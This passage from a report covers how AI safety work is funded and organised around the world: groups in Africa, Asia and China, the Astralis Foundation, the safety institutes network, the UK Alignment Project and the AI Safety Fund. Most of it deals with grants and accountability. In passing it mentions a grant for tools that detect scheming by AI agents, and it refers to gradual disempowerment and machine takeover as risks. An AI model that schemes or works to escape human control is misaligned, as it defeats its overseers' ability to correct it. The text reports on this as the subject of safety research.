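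The organiser reports almost no funding for this work and says most people in Africa do it alongside another job. Coefficient supported Abungu's doctorate at Cambridge, but that scholarship doesn't fund courses in African cities such as Ibadan.

The African groups also don't always know about each other. After the organiser published an account of the work, a reader replied with a list of African researchers and centres. The organiser already knew of ILINA and the Cape Town hub but had never heard of CASA, another centre on the list. The estimate of ten or fewer is therefore probably too low. With a directory and a monthly call like those of ENAIS, the organiser would have learned of CASA at very little cost and without any grant. It is too early to judge whether the newer West African groups will last, and the closures in Brazil and Mexico are a reason for caution.

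### Southeast Asia, Hong Kong and India

AI Safety Asia has chosen to work mainly with governments and civil society. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Asia (AISA)* describes it as a non-profit that trains people in the region, does policy research and brings different generations together, starting in Southeast Asia. The group has advertised for someone to train officials and civil society leaders in practical AI governance across the ten or so countries of the regional bloc ASEAN. Luminate's $110,000 in funding covered 12 months. That is enough for a small team or a few workshops, but it comes to about $10,000 per country if spread across the whole bloc.

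The Singapore AI Safety Hub has a larger backer, the Astralis Foundation, whose regional plans explicitly include Singapore. Singapore also has diplomatic advantages. It brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to produce the Singapore Consensus, a shared list of safety research priorities. A hub there can meet Americans and Chinese who might find it awkward to visit each other.

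AI Safety Hong Kong hopes the city can play a similar part. It says a growing number of people cross from Shenzhen to attend its events. The group has been turning away about half of the people who register for its reading groups, and it proposed expanding them to more than 40 places in a funding appeal on Manifund. It also planned two five-week introductory fellowships of 10 to 15 people each, using BlueDot's curriculum with extra readings from Chinese and regional perspectives. It wants student societies at two or three universities besides the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and has arranged to host cohorts of ML4Good and TARA, a technical training programme.

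Most of these are plans for the following 12 months. The oversubscribed reading groups are better evidence, since they show that people already want to come. A funder could also reach more of them cheaply, because a group that turns away half its applicants for lack of space doesn't need to spend money finding participants.

Funders such as BlueDot and Lightcone Commons have great difficulty sending money to India, although people there do find the field. Bengaluru was one of the five best-represented cities in AI Safety Collab's spring 2025 round. An Indian student can take the free courses and join SPAR, but then has no further options at the stage where someone in London could apply for a career-transition grant. Unless an Indian donor pays for local meeting space and organisers, the country will probably continue to supply participants to programmes elsewhere.

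### China's own networks

China's field has grown largely outside the networks described so far. Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a coalition that could represent the country in international discussions of frontier AI and advise the government. According to Carnegie's account, which *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* quotes, an internationally connected group of policy experts developed CnAISDA to fit China's domestic politics. Because it is a coalition of existing institutions, the government doesn't have to favour one of them.

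CnAISDA has no staff of its own and almost no budget, but its members have salaries and offices elsewhere and can credibly claim government support. This limits the comparison with ENAIS, which also had little money. A volunteer network in Europe could not get the same standing by copying CnAISDA's structure, which is better suited to countries that already have several strong institutions, none of which represents the others.

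Chinese research is growing too. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks the subject, counted 57 frontier AI safety papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. The rise is almost 60%, though single months can be unusual. Most of the research groups are at universities, and there are no good figures for how much money reaches independent researchers. Chinese doctoral students in university laboratories may not need foreign field-builders, but people outside universities probably have few places to apply for funding, particularly as BlueDot can't send grants to China either.

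### Astralis Foundation's regional strategy

Among the large funders, the Astralis Foundation, a British not-for-profit with a Swedish sister foundation, has the clearest plan for where its money should go. When recruiting its first staff, it expected to have $15 million to $45 million in its first year and a team of five to ten, led by "a major European philanthropist", according to Escape the City's *Astralis Foundation*. It now says that no single donor dominates.

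Astralis Foundation's main pooled fund, Shared Horizons, began as a pilot in which five donors gave $5.8 million to 11 organisations. The foundation then advertised for someone to lead the fund and spend $15 million in the following year, while advising donors on another $10 million to $20 million. The job advert, *AI Governance Fund Lead*, prioritised Europe and China and set a three-year goal of becoming the leading funder of international AI governance outside the United States. Grants would range from $50,000 for exploratory work to over $2 million across several years.

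The advert gave two reasons for choosing these regions. European and Chinese rules will strongly affect how companies develop AI everywhere, and both places have little philanthropic money or expertise for the subject relative to their importance. It also argued that European money "commands a premium" there. A Brussels think tank that wants officials' trust, or a Chinese institute under political scrutiny, may well find it easier to accept money from a European foundation than from an American technology fortune. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy, which should strengthen this advantage.

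A later advert, summarised by Tangerine Feed, widened the possible specialities to Asia (particularly China and Singapore), European policy, field-building, middle powers and public understanding. By then the foundation had raised over $30 million from more than 15 donors. In August 2026 it reported mobilising more than $60 million that year and expected to reach about $100 million by December. It aims to make another $100 million in grants in 2027. Manifund lists 12 staff for the foundation and names the Singapore AI Safety Hub, the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI, and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance as grantees. The foundation is also considering work on overseeing AI companies.

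Astralis Foundation normally finds its own grantees, so groups outside its staff's networks have had little chance of funding. In autumn 2026 it made an exception and opened a call with Macroscopic for work on middle powers, meaning countries that matter in AI but don't rival the United States or China. The call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offered around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. The first application was meant to take under an hour. Applications closed on 23 October, with final decisions promised within eight weeks.

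The call argues that middle powers have influence through chip supply chains, data centres, capital, diplomacy and skilled people, and that they could also act as independent evaluators or as neutral parties who check that others keep an agreement. It cites the EU's rules for frontier AI companies, Britain's invention of the AI safety institute and the Singapore Consensus as evidence that these countries have already made AI safer. The projects it invited included ways for middle powers to build and use this influence, ways to help the great powers coordinate, and efforts to enlarge the field.

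Astralis's call names Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU as examples. All are rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America. Astralis said it was also open to proposals from other plausible countries. A Brazilian team could have made a good case by citing Brazil's long history of brokering between larger powers, which is close to one of the things Astralis wanted. But it would have had to justify its country's inclusion, which a Dutch team would not.

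Astralis looks for countries that have influence and too little funding, so it funds more places than most large AI safety funders but doesn't try to cover the world. Brussels and Singapore do well on these criteria, but Ibadan does badly because it has little influence, no matter how few people work on AI safety there.

### The case for concentrating money

The companies that build the most powerful systems are in a few American and Chinese cities, where the national governments can regulate them directly. A law in Peru can restrict how people use a model there but has little effect on how an American company trains it. Even the EU, a far larger market, has postponed its main obligations for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 and simplified some of its rules. Smaller countries would find it even harder to get a company to change its plans.

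Some people in the less-reached regions agree. A reader of the Latin American map had studied the choices open to early-career people in Chile and found that they strongly preferred local projects but could seldom show that these would have much impact. The reader thought most of the best opportunities were in the United States, China, Britain or the EU, and called this sad. A Brazilian who had worked on AI's effects for about three years found that the country's debate mixed up regulation, misinformation and social media policy so much that it was hard to know where to contribute.

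Organisations are also shifting towards San Francisco. BlueDot moved its headquarters there in 2026 and is building a campus for more than 200 people. The Astralis Foundation's advert for its governance fund listed Brussels, London, Stockholm, China, Singapore and Vienna as preferred locations for candidates. A later advert added San Francisco and dropped China. Organisations have good practical reasons to be near donors and AI researchers, but each move also makes it easier for the next organisation to justify following.

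### The case for spreading it

AI safety involves more than influencing the companies. If international agreements fail or governments weaken them, national law may be the last protection people have, especially against their own state's misuse of AI. Countries therefore need people who know enough to write that law. African delegations often arrive at negotiations on AI standards with little technical support. The organiser in Ibadan, who also has an appointment with the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, has seen how this affects the talks.

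Countries such as Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia have led international negotiations. A treaty on advanced AI would need support from many countries that don't build it, and officials are more likely to support an idea that advisers they trust at home have already examined. Advisers need years to do this, so funding that starts only when negotiations begin would come too late.

Supporters of spreading funding across more regions often also argue that each new person makes a large difference where few people work on AI safety. This argument is weak on its own, because the only person in a country working on a problem can still have no way to affect it. It is much stronger when someone can describe how the work would matter, such as by running safety tests in languages that companies neglect or advising a ministry that is about to write its first AI law.

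The choice is less stark than it sounds, given the amounts involved. One per cent of the $1 billion that Coefficient was on track to commit in 2026 is $10 million, more than twelve times the estimated total for Latin America. Moving that much would hardly affect research in Berkeley. Staff time is a bigger obstacle than money, because someone has to find applicants in unfamiliar countries and judge them fairly.

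How long funding lasts probably matters more than how many countries receive it. With $10 million, a funder could make 50 one-year grants of $200,000, or support ten places at $200,000 a year for five years. The second plan leaves out most countries. But Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship suggest that a region can start programmes fairly easily and still lose them, and officials and universities are unlikely to partner with an organisation that may not exist next year. Very small grants for student groups and courses can still go almost anywhere, because little is lost when one ends.

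### Whether catastrophic risk displaces local harms

Some critics object to this kind of field-building in any region. Drawing on arguments associated with Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, they say that talk of extinction serves priorities that come from Silicon Valley and draws attention, funding and legitimacy away from people whom AI systems are already harming. In Latin America, most public debate about AI concerns bias, lost jobs, surveillance and the extraction of data. On this view, a foreign funder who pays young researchers there to study superintelligence is drawing them away from problems that affect their own communities.

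There is little evidence for the criticism as a claim about money. The $800,000 that Open Philanthropy is thought to have spent in Latin America came from a programme on catastrophic risk, and nothing suggests that digital rights groups would otherwise have received it. Coefficient has also offered much more for work on more immediate effects. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes Coefficient's call for work on health and wellbeing as AI advances, with particular attention to people in low- and middle-income countries. Coefficient expected to give $10 million to $30 million for research, policy, field-building and putting ideas into practice. This single call covered the whole world, but even the lower figure is far more than safety groups in Latin America have received.

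AI Safety Asia is a more awkward case because its $110,000 grant from Luminate might otherwise have gone to a group fighting disinformation. Luminate classed the grant as work on information ecosystems, a heading that would also suit such a group. One grant isn't enough to show that this happens often, and AI Safety Asia's training may well cover disinformation too.

The attention that field-building takes up is harder to defend, because people and institutions have little to spare. If a ministry has only one adviser on AI, an afternoon spent on loss of control takes time away from problems such as an algorithm that wrongly denies people benefits. A talented student choosing a thesis faces the same trade-off. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. A researcher could start by asking participants in these courses what they worked on before and what they do now.

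The most common reply is that the two sets of worries partly overlap. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI makes their participation less necessary, without the need for a sudden takeover by a machine. Latin American writers have long described a similar loss of influence when a country comes to depend on foreign companies for infrastructure it can't replace. The Brazilian researcher behind the 2026 map thinks superintelligence and sovereignty can be the same concern over different timescales.

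Some work both reduces present harm and helps make models safer. Testing whether a model protects one minority from abuse but leaves another exposed can reveal both discrimination and unreliable safeguards. The tools for Yoruba and Hausa speakers are useful now, and building them shows whose values a model has learned. Other work serves only one aim, such as limits on training the largest models, which would not help someone wrongly denied benefits, or better benefits software, which would not stop a dangerous model. A small group with time for only one of these has to choose between them.

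The criticism is strongest when a foreign funder chooses what an organisation works on. A Brazilian institute might decide to start with cybercrime, biological risks, and failures of safeguards in Portuguese, as the 2026 map recommends, and its work could still help developers abroad. It loses that choice if its grant is tied to a curriculum and a research agenda from Berkeley. Funders could avoid much of the problem by paying an organisation's salaries and rent for several years and letting it choose its own subjects, though some groups would choose subjects the funder considers less important.

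## Government and industry programmes that fund work across borders

Private donors supply most of the money described so far. Governments and AI companies also pay for AI safety work in other countries, but mainly for research and testing at established institutions. They tend to announce money long before anyone receives it.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched an international network of AI safety institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its ten initial members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement, but the United States later named Kenya as the tenth member instead, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper by the think tank CSIS. The members first met in San Francisco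 in November 2024.

According to the mission statement in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the institutes planned to share research results, develop common ways to test advanced AI, agree on how to interpret the tests, and share information and tools with countries in every region. All four plans include the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member promised to share anything specific.

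American, British and Singaporean experts had already led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, covering its general knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and how often it made things up when working from a given text. NIST, which housed the American institute, reported in *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* that small differences in method could affect the results. Two institutes could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model just because they had tested it differently, which is a good reason to share methods.

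The mission statement calls the network a forum and provides for neither a budget nor a secretariat. Members pay for their own institutes, and their resources differ widely. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* gives these figures from 2024:

| Institute | Funding | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £100M | Initial investment |
| EU AI Office | €46.5M | Set-up |
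| Canada | 50M Canadian dollars | Five years |
| Singapore | $37M | Set-up grant in 2022 |
| United States | $10M | 2024/25 |

The Future Society's *Safer together* (2024) proposed a secretariat whose duties would include finding money for the network. If the UN or the OECD hosted it, members could contribute in proportion to their GDP, but the host's procedures might slow the work down. A secretariat in one country would be more stable but might seem biased towards that country.

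After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members settled on a lighter arrangement, with Britain as "Network Coordinator". The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, mentions no shared budget. The members also renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The announcement focuses on measuring AI well enough for people to trust and adopt it, and does not mention the earlier plan to help countries in every region take part.

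In 2026 the same ten members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and finding out what a model can do at its best. France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to begin with quick, cheap tests and to ask which results would change a decision. A small organisation in Nairobi or São Paulo could use this advice but would still need funding for the tests.

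### The $11 million announced at the launch

Just before the San Francisco meeting, governments and donors committed "more than $11 million" to research on the risks of synthetic content, such as AI-generated sexual images and impersonation. NIST's list gives these amounts:

| Source | Commitment | Counted once |
|---|---|---|
| US Agency for International Development (USAID) | $3.8M in that fiscal year | $3.8M |
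| Knight Foundation | $3M | $3M |
| South Korea | $1.8M a year for four years | $1.8M |
| CSIRO, Australia's science agency | 2.2M Australian dollars a year | $1.42M |
| AI Safety Fund | $1M | $1M |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 for 2025 | $0.25M |
| Total | | $11.27M |

The published total adds up only if it counts one year of South Korea's money. Counting all four years would bring it to about $16.7 million. Some of the spending may not have been new, since NIST described CSIRO as already investing its share. The list also shows only what funders committed, not what they paid.

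USAID's share was about a third of the total and the only part reserved for work in the agency's partner countries. It was meant to help those countries research and use AI responsibly, and only some of it was for work on synthetic content.

Most of this money may never have arrived. On 10 March 2025, less than four months after the announcement, the US government said it was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes. Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* (2025) reported that the cancelled work included AI projects to detect tuberculosis and warn of famine. It also included a programme with Mozilla, with $1.8 million at risk, that taught responsible computing in Kenya, South Africa and other countries. USAID officially closed on 1 July 2025, according to Aspen Digital's *Reimagining AI in the Wake of USAID* (2025). Neither account traces the $3.8 million,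 so USAID may have spent some of it before the cuts.

### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has a much clearer record of turning promises into grants. It launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 new partners raised the total to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The backers fall into three groups:

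- **Public bodies:** the British, Canadian and Australian institutes, two British research funders (UKRI and ARIA) and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which provides computing.
- **Philanthropic funders and investors:** Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

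OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, or about 21% of the total. Most of the other backers' shares are not public.

The partners share reviewing more fully than they share money. Each funder can score applications by its own criteria and set its own grant terms. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects that CIFAR is supporting, all at Canadian universities. Each project receives $165,000 for one year, for a total of $660,000 across the four, and may get a second year. Canadian money therefore stayed in Canada, although the researchers went through an international competition. This arrangement makes it easier for governments to join, but it does little for applicants from countries with no funder in the coalition, unless another partner will pay.

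OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that its grant did not influence the selection and only let the project fund more of the proposals that had already passed review. This is plausible for the first round, because OpenAI announced its support five months after applications closed. In a later round, the rules would let OpenAI score applications itself.

### How the institute chose projects

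The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the process:

1. By 10 September 2025, applicants submitted an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would produce and when, and 200 on the budget.
2. After checks on the host organisation, experts at the institute assessed whether the idea was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. Applicants had to pass on all five counts.
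3. Each shortlisted team worked with one of these experts, called a Research Sponsor, for three or four weeks to improve its proposal.
4. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full applications. Individual funders could add their own scores before the final decisions.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7% of all applicants and 59% of those shortlisted. The sponsors' help went to people who already had a good chance of being funded. Applicants rejected at the first stage got no individual feedback.

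Under the timetable, decisions were due between 5 and 19 November, eight to ten weeks after the deadline. The institute announced the awards on 20 February 2026, though successful applicants may have heard earlier.

### Who could apply

Researchers of any nationality could apply to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project through a university, non-profit or company in any country. The institute's *How to apply* also invited independent teams. But *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with an eligible organisation throughout the grant. Most doctoral students could take part only as collaborators. If the lead researcher moved to another university, the agreement would end.

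The timing of payments was another obstacle. Grantees are paid monthly in arrears after reporting on progress, and can get one payment in advance only in exceptional cases. For a one-year project costing £450,000, the grantee would need to find about £37,500 to cover the first month. A large university can manage that, but a new non-profit may have to borrow.

These rules excluded many of the people whom private field-building funds support. A city group could not use the money to pay an organiser, and the institute would not pay for training because it expected teams to have the skills already. However, the rules did not exclude India, where BlueDot cannot send grants. A professor in Chennai could apply through a university, although Indian restrictions on foreign contributions might still cause difficulties.

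### What the Alignment Project awarded

The 60 projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, so at least 34 of the countries with applicants received no funding. Without the number of applications from each country, it's impossible to tell whether strong proposals came from only a few places or the funders' preferences mattered more.

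If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was about £450,000. One grant went to economists at Yale and MIT who are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. Another went to Stanford researchers whose training method is meant to make it easier to predict what a model will learn. Grants like these can bring established researchers from other subjects into the field without requiring them to take a fellowship or move to Berkeley.

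A third grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is also one of the Alignment Project's expert advisers. The UK AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, and its assessment rules cover conflicts of interest. Outsiders could judge more easily whether the rules worked if the institute named who decided on each grant.

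The £27 million is the amount awarded, and payments will have risen more slowly because most projects were due to last 6 to 24 months and grantees receive money in arrears.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute said that a second round would open in the summer. It later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who had spent the spring preparing for the second round had to look for other funding.

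The UK AI Security Institute also had smaller programmes. Its Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad. The institute aimed to process each application in eight to ten weeks. An earlier scheme supported 20 projects on AI's risks to systems such as finance and healthcare.

### Countries without an institute

Five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the AI summit in India on the day Britain announced the Alignment Project's awards. Urvashi Aneja, founder of Digital Futures Lab, one of the five, said many countries were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Research organisations in those countries could supply some of the missing evidence because they see how people use AI in clinics, schools and courts.

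Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) names the other founders as the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. They planned five projects for the first year:

- tests of how well models work in different languages
- a classification of the ways AI can harm women and girls
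- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs
- an assessment of AI tools for health workers

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation explained why translation alone isn't enough. In some local languages, a pregnant woman whose waters have broken says, literally, that she has "thrown away water". A health chatbot could translate every word correctly and still miss the emergency. Tests for such errors are hard to extend to every language that needs them. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and the Masakhane African Language Hub is working on 50.

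The new network seems to have little money of its own to give. Microsoft promised to invest in infrastructure and data sharing, but Digital Watch's record of the launch gives no budget and mentions no grants programme. The volunteer in Ibadan who builds language tools might find useful partners there, but would probably still need a salary from elsewhere.

Speakers at the launch also disagreed about how much another network would help. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, called it "timely but also late", because his country was the only Global South member of the institutes' network. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras pointed out that other safety networks were also starting in Africa, in China and through the UN. He wanted them to coordinate and to concentrate on problems that no country could solve alone. Otherwise the same few experts could be attending every network's meetings.

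Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) is a public body that funds research in developing countries. Its Artificial Intelligence for Development programme (AI4D) also receives British aid money. AI4D's remit includes uses of AI in areas such as health and farming, so its whole budget can't be counted as AI safety funding.

The United Nations has been considering how to fund AI training and infrastructure in poorer countries. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, its members asked for options for voluntary financing. That request did not itself create a fund with money to spend, and it is unclear how much donors have since contributed to one. At the launch in India, a UN official suggested that the Global South network contribute to the UN's dialogue on AI governance and its scientific panel. Taking part might give the network more influence, but neither provides grants.

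### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with Jaan Tallinn and three foundations. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, managed the fund, which had over $10 million.

In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing down, and the Forum, which is the companies' own association, took over the fund. The fund pays for research into the risks of the companies' products. Seven months before the announcement, NIST had described it as "independently administered".

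The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. Nearly all went to organisations in the United States, Britain and Canada. Recipients included Apollo Research, which was building tools to detect scheming by AI agents, and Morgan State University, which was comparing people's performance in cybersecurity with and without AI.

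None of the 11 project titles mentions synthetic content, although the fund had committed $1 million to the subject in San Francisco and invited proposals on it. Some of the projects may still count, because the commitment also covered safeguards against dangerous model outputs in general. This makes it hard to check whether the fund kept its pledge, even though it names every recipient.

The AI Safety Fund appears to be spending its remaining money. The 11 grants used about half of the original money, an earlier group of grantees received some of the rest, and the Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrow, urgent research projects. The Forum has not announced that the fund will close.

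According to Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in "AI resilience" grants, about 13 times the AI Safety Fund's original size. The grants remain unlisted.

### Comparison with private funders

| Programme | Size of grant | Time to a decision | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1M | 8 to 10 weeks planned, 5 months to announcement | Lead applicant must have an employer |
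| UK Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 | 8 to 10 weeks planned | Universities and non-profits |
| AI Safety Fund | About $455,000 on average | No figure | Calls on chosen subjects |
| SFF main round, 2026 | About $549,000 on average | About 5 months | Most applicants need a speculation grant first |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | No figure | About 2 months | Payments to India and Russia are close to impossible |
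| BlueDot Rapid Grant | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days | No payments to 23 countries and territories |

Government funders can be as fast as private ones. The Alignment Project planned to decide about as quickly as Lightcone Commons, and after its deadline it took about as long to announce awards as SFF did in 2026. The bigger difference is in small grants, where neither the British government nor the AI Safety Fund has an equivalent of BlueDot's Rapid Grants for people with no employer.

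The Alignment Project's £27 million was worth about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution. That is more than SFF recommended in 2025, but less than 4% of what Coefficient Giving was on track to commit in 2026. Governments therefore do little to reduce the field's dependence on its largest private funder. But some universities may find public research grants, like European philanthropy, easier to accept.

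Public money is more exposed to politics. The end of USAID disrupted tuberculosis detection, famine warnings and computing courses at once, for reasons largely unrelated to how well they worked. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations warned that the American institute depended on yearly decisions by Congress, whereas Britain had promised to maintain its institute's annual funding until 2030. A long commitment gives some protection, but the missing second round of the Alignment Project shows that an institute with secure funding can still change its grant programmes at short notice.

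Private money can disappear just as suddenly, as groups in Latin America found when FTX collapsed. Coalitions such as the Alignment Project spread this risk because a company or foundation might continue if a government withdrew. However, the British institute's staff run the applications, advise shortlisted teams and organise the reviews. If the British government withdrew, the other funders would have to find someone else to do this work before holding another round.

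## Who the coordinators answer to

The UK AI Security Institute answers to ministers, who answer to Parliament and, every few years, to voters. Private funders and networks are not accountable to the public in this way. Coefficient Giving, Kairos and ENAIS have to satisfy their donors, keep the cooperation of the groups they help, and obey the law. Their decisions also affect people who have never heard of them, particularly when a grant pays for work on AI policy.

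### Donors, grantees and the public

Donors have the most control because they can stop giving. SFF's S-process gives them further control by letting them decide how much to rely on each evaluator. An evaluator in SFF's 2026 round criticised most of the process in *SFF is very suboptimal*, but agreed that it keeps grants responsive to the funders' views and avoids giving anyone else large-scale power.

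Small donors have less control and information than large ones. Longview Philanthropy advises people who give at least $1 million a year and opens its private funds to those giving over $100,000. According to Manifund, the only figure Longview publishes for any of these funds is the number of organisations its Frontier AI Fund supported in its first nine months, which was 18. Someone who gives $50 a month to a pooled fund has to rely on public reports or on an outside evaluator who has studied the fund.

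Grantees can complain or look for money elsewhere, but this helps only if they have an alternative. A local group can ignore ENAIS without losing funding, since ENAIS gives it none, but a university group that falls out with Kairos may struggle to find another funder. SFF's applicants face different evaluators each year, and its critic says nobody is responsible for following an organisation from one round to the next. A rejected group can reapply, but it may have to explain itself to evaluators who don't know it. None of the main funds seems to offer a formal appeal.

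The public has the least influence. Charity regulators check whether spending serves a charitable purpose, but not whether it is wise. For example, an engineer whose job is training large models has a stake in whether donors fund a campaign to halt such training, but can oppose the campaign only through ordinary politics.

| Instrument | Examples | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Two members at the company that runs SFF, five at ENAIS in 2025, six across Astralis's two legal entities | Donors and regulators |
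| Conflict-of-interest rules | The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | Applicants and the public |
| Public list of grants | Coefficient Giving, EA Funds, BlueDot, Manifund | Anyone with time to read it |
| Written account of grants | The Long-Term Future Fund, until March 2024 | Small donors and applicants |
| Outside evaluation | Giving What We Can | Small donors |
| Advisory panel | Nine organisations that advise SFF's operator | The fund itself |
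| Formal appeal | No known example among the main funds | Rejected applicants |

### People with several roles

The same people often hold roles at more than one fund. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Caleb Parikh is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons and a part-time adviser to the Transformative AI Fund. He led the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which put about $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme.

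None of this is improper in itself, and people with several roles can warn one fund about a problem they noticed at another. But an applicant who has annoyed one of them may have fewer independent chances than there are funders. The usual safeguard is for evaluators to declare their connections and stay out of decisions about friends, employers and competitors.

Anonymity makes this hard for outsiders to check. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of that year's twelve evaluators. The other three chose to remain anonymous, as did two of the twelve in 2026. The fund also lets its Speculators remain anonymous. Jaan Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers selects them, and they control which applications are guaranteed a place in a round.

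Evaluators have good reasons to want anonymity. The applicants they reject may be colleagues, and evaluators whose identities are known can expect a lot of lobbying. A fund could keep their names private and still disclose more by stating beside each grant whether anyone who supported it had declared a connection to the recipient.

### What the grant lists leave out

Coefficient Giving publishes hundreds of grants with their amounts, more than many of its peers do. But in autumn 2026 its list lacked three of the biggest commitments it had announced that year: $160 million for Resolution, over $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for the institute meant to involve mathematicians in AI safety.

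The three add up to more than $240 million. Coefficient listed 75 grants from its main AI fund for 2026 up to mid-October, and they total almost exactly the same amount. Adding its fund for catastrophic risks in general brings the listed total to $287 million, which is less than Coefficient says it committed in August alone.

Delay probably explains most of the gap. Coefficient often adds grants to the list long after making them. It also seems to change their dates or categories, since the catastrophic-risk fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks. Coefficient had announced all three missing grants itself, so it doesn't seem to have been hiding them, but anyone who relied on the list would have been misled about where most of the money was going. Coefficient could avoid this by adding a provisional entry whenever it announces a grant.

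Smaller funders' lists also have gaps. On 1 November, BlueDot reported 1,181 Rapid Grants worth $3.5 million, but its website listed only 851 of them, worth $2.1 million. Manifund expects the Tactical Opportunities Fund to give away $40 million in 2026 with about one full-time member of staff, but the fund's website showed only a "Coming Soon" notice.

Funders also differ in what they count as giving. The OpenAI Foundation counts approved grant agreements towards its goal of $1 billion in a year. According to press coverage cited by Manifund, by late September it had approved over $750 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, the only money grantees could spend by then.

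### Reports that explain the grants

A list of grant recipients and amounts doesn't show whether a fund's managers have good judgement. If the LTFF paid someone $40,000 for six months of research, a donor would want to know what the managers hoped the work would achieve and whether they would make the same grant again. The LTFF used to discuss some of its grants in narrative payout reports. The last one covers May 2023 to March 2024, so the fund went more than two years without another before it closed in August 2026.

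Its public database is incomplete too. EA Funds' payout data list 823 LTFF grants worth $35.5 million, while the database contains 700 worth $30.6 million. Some recipients may have wanted privacy, but the fund could still have published the number of private grants and their total value.

Writing reports would have delayed some decisions by managers who worked part time. Skipping the reports did the public little harm in any one month, but after two years donors had little basis for judging the fund beyond its managers' reputations.

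As of 1 November, the Transformative AI Fund had not published any grants or the first of its promised quarterly reports. It was not unusually late, because it still had two months to meet its deadline and the database contained no grants from that summer for any of the EA Funds.

### One fund in eight was ready for evaluation

Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, tries to help small donors by studying how funds make decisions and whether each fund is among the most cost-effective options in its area. Since 2023 it had relied on two funds for its recommendations on catastrophic risks, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, and both decided to close in 2026.

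Giving What We Can then approached eight possible replacements, but only Longview's fund for nuclear weapons policy was available and ready for evaluation, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). It aimed to finish that evaluation by December and run several more in early 2027. Until then, it will hold back at least part of the money it receives from October onwards. Donors who want to give sooner can choose from the funds on its website that it hasn't evaluated.

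Some of the seven funds were probably too new to evaluate, so this isn't evidence that they were all avoiding scrutiny. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation once it has a record to examine. An evaluation can also quickly become useless. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* explains that the 2023 assessment of the LTFF doesn't carry over to its successor, which has new managers and a somewhat different remit.

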